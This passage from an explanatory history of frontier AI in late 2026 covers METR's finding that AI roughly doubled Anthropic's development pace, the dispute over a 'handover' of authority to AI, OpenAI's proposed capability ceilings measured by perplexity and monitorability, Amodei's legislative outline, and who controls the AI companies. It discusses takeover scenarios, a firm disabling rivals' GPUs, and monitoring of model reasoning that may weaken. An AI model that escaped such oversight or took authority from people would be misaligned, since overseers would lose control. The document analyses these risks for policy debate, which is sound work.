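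Amodei argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage. He thinks that if companies coordinated their pace, they could have time for safety work and keep their commercial advantage, and the United States could keep its lead. The four company heads could support this without trusting one another, because each would lose less by slowing down if the others had to do the same.

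Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but disagrees that the industry should restrain itself. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Amodei is closer to this view than Karpf acknowledges, because he also wants the government to require evaluators. Until it does, evaluators can report that a company has broken its promises, but they can't make the company stop.

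The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raises the opposite concern, that the rules would be too effective at protecting the companies that asked for them. Large companies can afford to comply with expensive regulation, but new competitors may not survive it. The magazine also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. But Open Philanthropy has paid for part of its work, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

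These connections do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and its report on the July attack was unflattering to the industry. But a company that chooses its evaluators, and in Accenture's case pays them, can replace them. A public regulator could instead choose the evaluators and charge the companies a fee. That would address the conflict of interest but not the burden on small competitors, which would depend on whether the rules covered only the largest models.

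On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which set the first shared rules. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its auditors may be enough if the companies are in a trust dilemma, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the accord has no penalty for cheating.

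The accord also does not bind China. Four days earlier, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced that the two governments would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks about the technology. The United States called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange for no later than November.

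## October to December 2026: The dispute over limits and human control

In October 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". GPUs are the chips used to train and run AI models, so a firm that disabled everyone else's would have no rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky had used almost the same image in 2022, as an example of what the owner of a safe AI might have to do to stop others from building an unsafe one.

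A firm that could do this would have the purest form of decisive strategic advantage. It might save the world from a careless competitor, but everyone would then depend on the goodwill of that firm, or of its AI if the firm had lost control. Altman was describing the idea to his staff, and on 30 November he and Greg Brockman publicly rejected a race with one winner. By then the heads of several companies were arguing more about who would be in charge once superintelligence existed than about who would build it first.

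### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

That question is more pressing if AI is already doing much of the work of building its successors. On 5 November METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, published its findings on how much of this work AI was doing at Anthropic. Its researchers had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and studying data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this figure and thought the pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

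Their main evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate included three models that Anthropic had finished between July and October but not released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

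METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with much uncertainty. If that share applies to the index, the pace would have risen by less than a fifth without AI. Anthropic's researchers still ran the work and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, they guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run, so one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

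A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion, in which the pace would keep rising. But METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. The index may also exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

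Outsiders cannot judge these points, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a real danger in a race, so competition keeps the public from seeing how fast the race is going.

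The finding matters for Anthropic's own rules, which set a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR, which also saw a private version of the report, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from her own reading that Anthropic had already reached the threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is too close to two, and its interval too wide, for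 the data to show whether it had.

Several forecasters now expected self-improving AI sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's range started at 1.3. Peter Wildeford stressed that the acceleration appears only when unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put fully automated AI research less than a year away, but he had expected roughly this result and changed his own view little. His extrapolation rests on one company's test scores over one year, and the report is much better evidence that Anthropic has sped up than that it will keep speeding up.

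### The quarrel over a "handover"

In early November, Altman wrote on X that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should "ultimately constrain AI progress". The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he also opposed a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward. Later that month, he and Brockman spoke against a gradual "handover", in which people give AI systems more and more authority over decisions. People might choose this or drift into it under competitive pressure, and Altman said companies would have to guard against both, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

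He said more bluntly that offering the public a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if it also means "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future". On 22 November, after an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics, Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

Neither man named a company that wanted a handover. On 25 November, Axios reported that many people thought such remarks were aimed at Amodei. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources described a consensus among some Anthropic employees close to him that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Dean Ball of OpenAI called the idea "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added, "People don't always think it's good.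 Some people do." An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the account, saying that Amodei had consistently argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine it.

Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, but that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if the claim is true. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

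He then distinguished governing the world from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on tasks was "mixed". He thought automation could save many lives, but that society might want to slow it where it destroyed jobs. He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision, and he thought his rivals' products were no different from Anthropic's in this respect. He wrote that some chief executives repeated slogans about human control as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

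Amodei's denial is clear about governance, and nothing in the Axios account shows that he privately believes otherwise. But he could speak only for himself, and the report was about what some of his employees think. He also did not address some of his earlier remarks, as Agence France-Presse noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, published by The Straits Times. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, he had said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which could fit his distinction if he meant particular tasks. In late 2024 he had expected AI systems to become "the leaders" and give orders to people and other AI systems. That is harder to fit with the distinction, although he could have expected it without wanting it.

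His distinction is also hardest to apply to the task that Anthropic has automated the most. Writing software is an ordinary job, but writing the software for the next Claude helps determine what future AI systems will be like. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that "each new version of a Claude model directly accelerates development of the next". A company could give AI a great deal of authority in this way without anyone deciding that AI should govern.

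Amodei's competitors had their own reasons to attack the idea, as they privately worried that talk of ceding control would increase political opposition to AI. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had already cited the Book of Genesis to argue that humans, not machines, have dominion over the Earth. Elon Musk reposted Amodei's statement with the word "Interesting". He has predicted for over a decade that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". He regards that future as a danger and backs technology to link human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

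In his newsletter in early December, Mowshowitz, who opposed a handover of control to AI, welcomed how many others had also come out against it. But he thought that once superintelligence existed, there would be very strong pressure towards a handover, and that every known alternative looked worse in some way. "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," he wrote. His argument is close to Anthony Aguirre's story of a slow chief executive whose well-meaning staff take over because they cannot wait for her. Since everyone in the dispute says that people should stay in charge, it is more useful to ask what each company would give up to ensure this.

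### OpenAI's proposal for limits

OpenAI gave its answer on 30 November in "People must remain in control of the future". Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles:

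1. There should be limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.
2. A developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

OpenAI wants the first principle to apply even if developers solve alignment. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the company argues that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Aguirre had made the same point a year earlier when he separated control from alignment. This is a large concession from OpenAI, which had spent years describing alignment as the main obstacle to building superintelligence safely.

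The two founders also wrote that they wanted an industry with room for many successful companies, not a race with a "sole winner". OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a careful rival had assumed that one project might finish first. But under a shared ceiling, every company would have to stop at the same level, and arriving first would be worth much less because the others could catch up while the leader waited. The companies would still race to the ceiling, and then to be first to prove that they could safely go beyond it. Competing over that proof is roughly what Amodei meant by a race to the top.

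Altman and colleagues had proposed a different limit in May 2023. They suggested that developers might agree to let frontier capability grow only by a certain amount each year, and that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect any project above a certain size. The new proposal limits how far AI may advance before people have caught up with it, rather than how fast it advances. This fits the worry about human control better, but the new proposal doesn't include an inspection body.

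Altman admitted it was an odd position for him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026). He described the proposal as a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies cannot agree on a limit to AI capabilities unless they can measure those capabilities. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and called it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea the week before and published OpenAI's scores.

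To calculate perplexity, one gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose the next three words of a sentence are "the old mat", and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Real tests use very long texts and often split words into fragments, but the calculation is the same.

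Perplexity has advantages over exam-style tests. An exam stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly, but models can usually still get better at predicting a text. The scaling laws that Amodei helped discover describe perplexity, so a developer can estimate a model's score before training it. That would help in enforcing a limit, since it is easier to cancel a training run than to give up a finished model.

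However, perplexity is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were already worse at predicting the next word than quite small language models, which were not superintelligent. Someone would therefore have to work out separately which scores correspond to which abilities. Scores are also comparable only if companies test on the same text and divide it up in the same way, and a model that has memorized the text will score better than it should. Perhaps the most serious problem is that perplexity measures the results of a model's basic training. Later training by reward, better tools or more time to think can make a system far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

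OpenAI acknowledges part of this, since it wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. It also wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Researchers now do this by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it solves a problem. Brockman has warned that this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down. A limit based on monitorability would address the fear of losing control more directly than one based on prediction scores, but it would be harder to express as a number.

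Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Whether the proposal would change anything depends on those details. OpenAI complained in the same post that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and that pausing its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost". That gives it good reason to want common limits, but an agreement without an inspector and a penalty would leave it knowing little more about its rivals than before. By early December OpenAI had a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market.

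### Amodei's five parts for a law

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" on the same day. His September essay had asked companies to slow down together, and the new one was mostly about what Congress should require of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the five parts:

1. Companies must assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally.
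2. Government agencies, or outside testers that they license, must test the models, and the government can block any that it judges unsafe.
3. Every frontier company must accept embedded evaluators with access like that of employees.
4. A company may have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies must meet set safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

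The first two parts of Amodei's proposal would apply before a company trained a model or used it internally, and the government could stop both, subject to a defined administrative process. Under most earlier proposals, including Musk's idea that competitors review one another's models, checks would come before public release. Testers would look at biology, hacking, loss of control and other threats to national security. They would also try to steal a model's weights and the company's research secrets, to see how well the company protected them, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's fastest progress was in models it had not released, which is a good reason to cover internal use.

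The waiting period comes closer than anything else in the essay to limiting the speed of AI development. Anthropic, for example, finished training one unreleased model in July, a second in August or September and a third in September or October. Under a 60- to 90-day wait, the July model could not have helped with development until some time between the end of August and the end of October, when the third was nearly ready or already finished. Researchers could still have made progress with older models, but each new model would have sped up the development of its successors less. Evaluators would also have had two or three months to find a model's faults before it could pass them on to its successors.

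Amodei wanted the law to set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas and companies that complied still liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. A few weeks earlier, the press had obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices, and critics attacked it for overriding state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that any such override should be "scalpel-like", and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected that the draft was nothing like the very strong federal standard Anthropic had always said should come in exchange for overriding state laws. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would also ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Amodei's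 November outline is stricter on both points, though it is an essay rather than a bill.

He reported steps Anthropic had taken alone. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In October it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to its own risk teams' access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR employees can publish without the company's approval, subject only to limited redactions. This arrangement is separate from the heavily redacted November report and will be a better test of what Anthropic lets outsiders tell the public.

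A six-week delay matters to a company in a close race, but it is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year, at 1.9 times the old pace, would produce as much progress as about 87 weeks did before. In September, Amodei had hoped that a slowdown would gain an extra year or two for alignment research.

Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits would be great and that it could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with much of the proposed law but found no explanation of why Amodei believed that AI could be made safe, or of how he would find out if he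 was wrong. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, which would show how much of Amodei's objection depends on China.

Mowshowitz also doubted that the rules would bind a company that wanted to evade them, because it could write a risk report that met the letter of the law but revealed little. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had already failed to give their evaluators full employee-like access, since they had intellectual property to hide from them. Others objected to the proposal's aim. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence permanently, replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and that AI too powerful to control should be banned. Hot Air complained instead that Amodei's regulation would depend on institutions tied to Anthropic and its backers. A government-run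 licensing system could reduce that risk, provided that officials rather than the companies chose the testers.

### Who controls the companies

When Altman and Amodei say that people must stay in control, they mean people rather than machines. For now, the people with the most direct control over frontier AI are those who can appoint and dismiss the companies' directors, and at some companies very few people have that power.

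Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, each have a class of shares with ten votes apiece, and their founders own most of those shares. If a founder owns a tenth of a company in such shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder has about 53% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta, according to its 2025 proxy statement, so he can outvote all other shareholders combined. Larry Page and Sergey Brin jointly hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, according to its annual filings. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work and whom Musk once suspected of wanting to rule the world, is an employee of the company Page and Brin control.

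Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. Before the merger, SpaceX had told the Federal Communications Commission that Musk held about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. In 2017 his OpenAI co-founders had refused his terms because they feared giving him that kind of control.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep control away from any one owner. OpenAI describes itself as a nonprofit that "oversees and controls the for-profit" and has promised that this will not change. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept only about a quarter of the company's shares but gained the right to appoint and remove all its directors. But largely the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

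Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It had designed its trust so that people who own no shares would choose most of the board. But when it described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust therefore protects the company's mission better against a single impatient investor than against a large majority of shareholders who agree.

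Legal control can also fail when a board tries to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Almost all employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back as chief executive within five days. The employees had no votes, but they had power because OpenAI could not build anything without them. They used it to bring Altman back, and employees might also use it to restrain a chief executive. As AI takes over more of the research, the threat to leave will lose force, which will give more weight to the formal rights of founders, trustees and directors.
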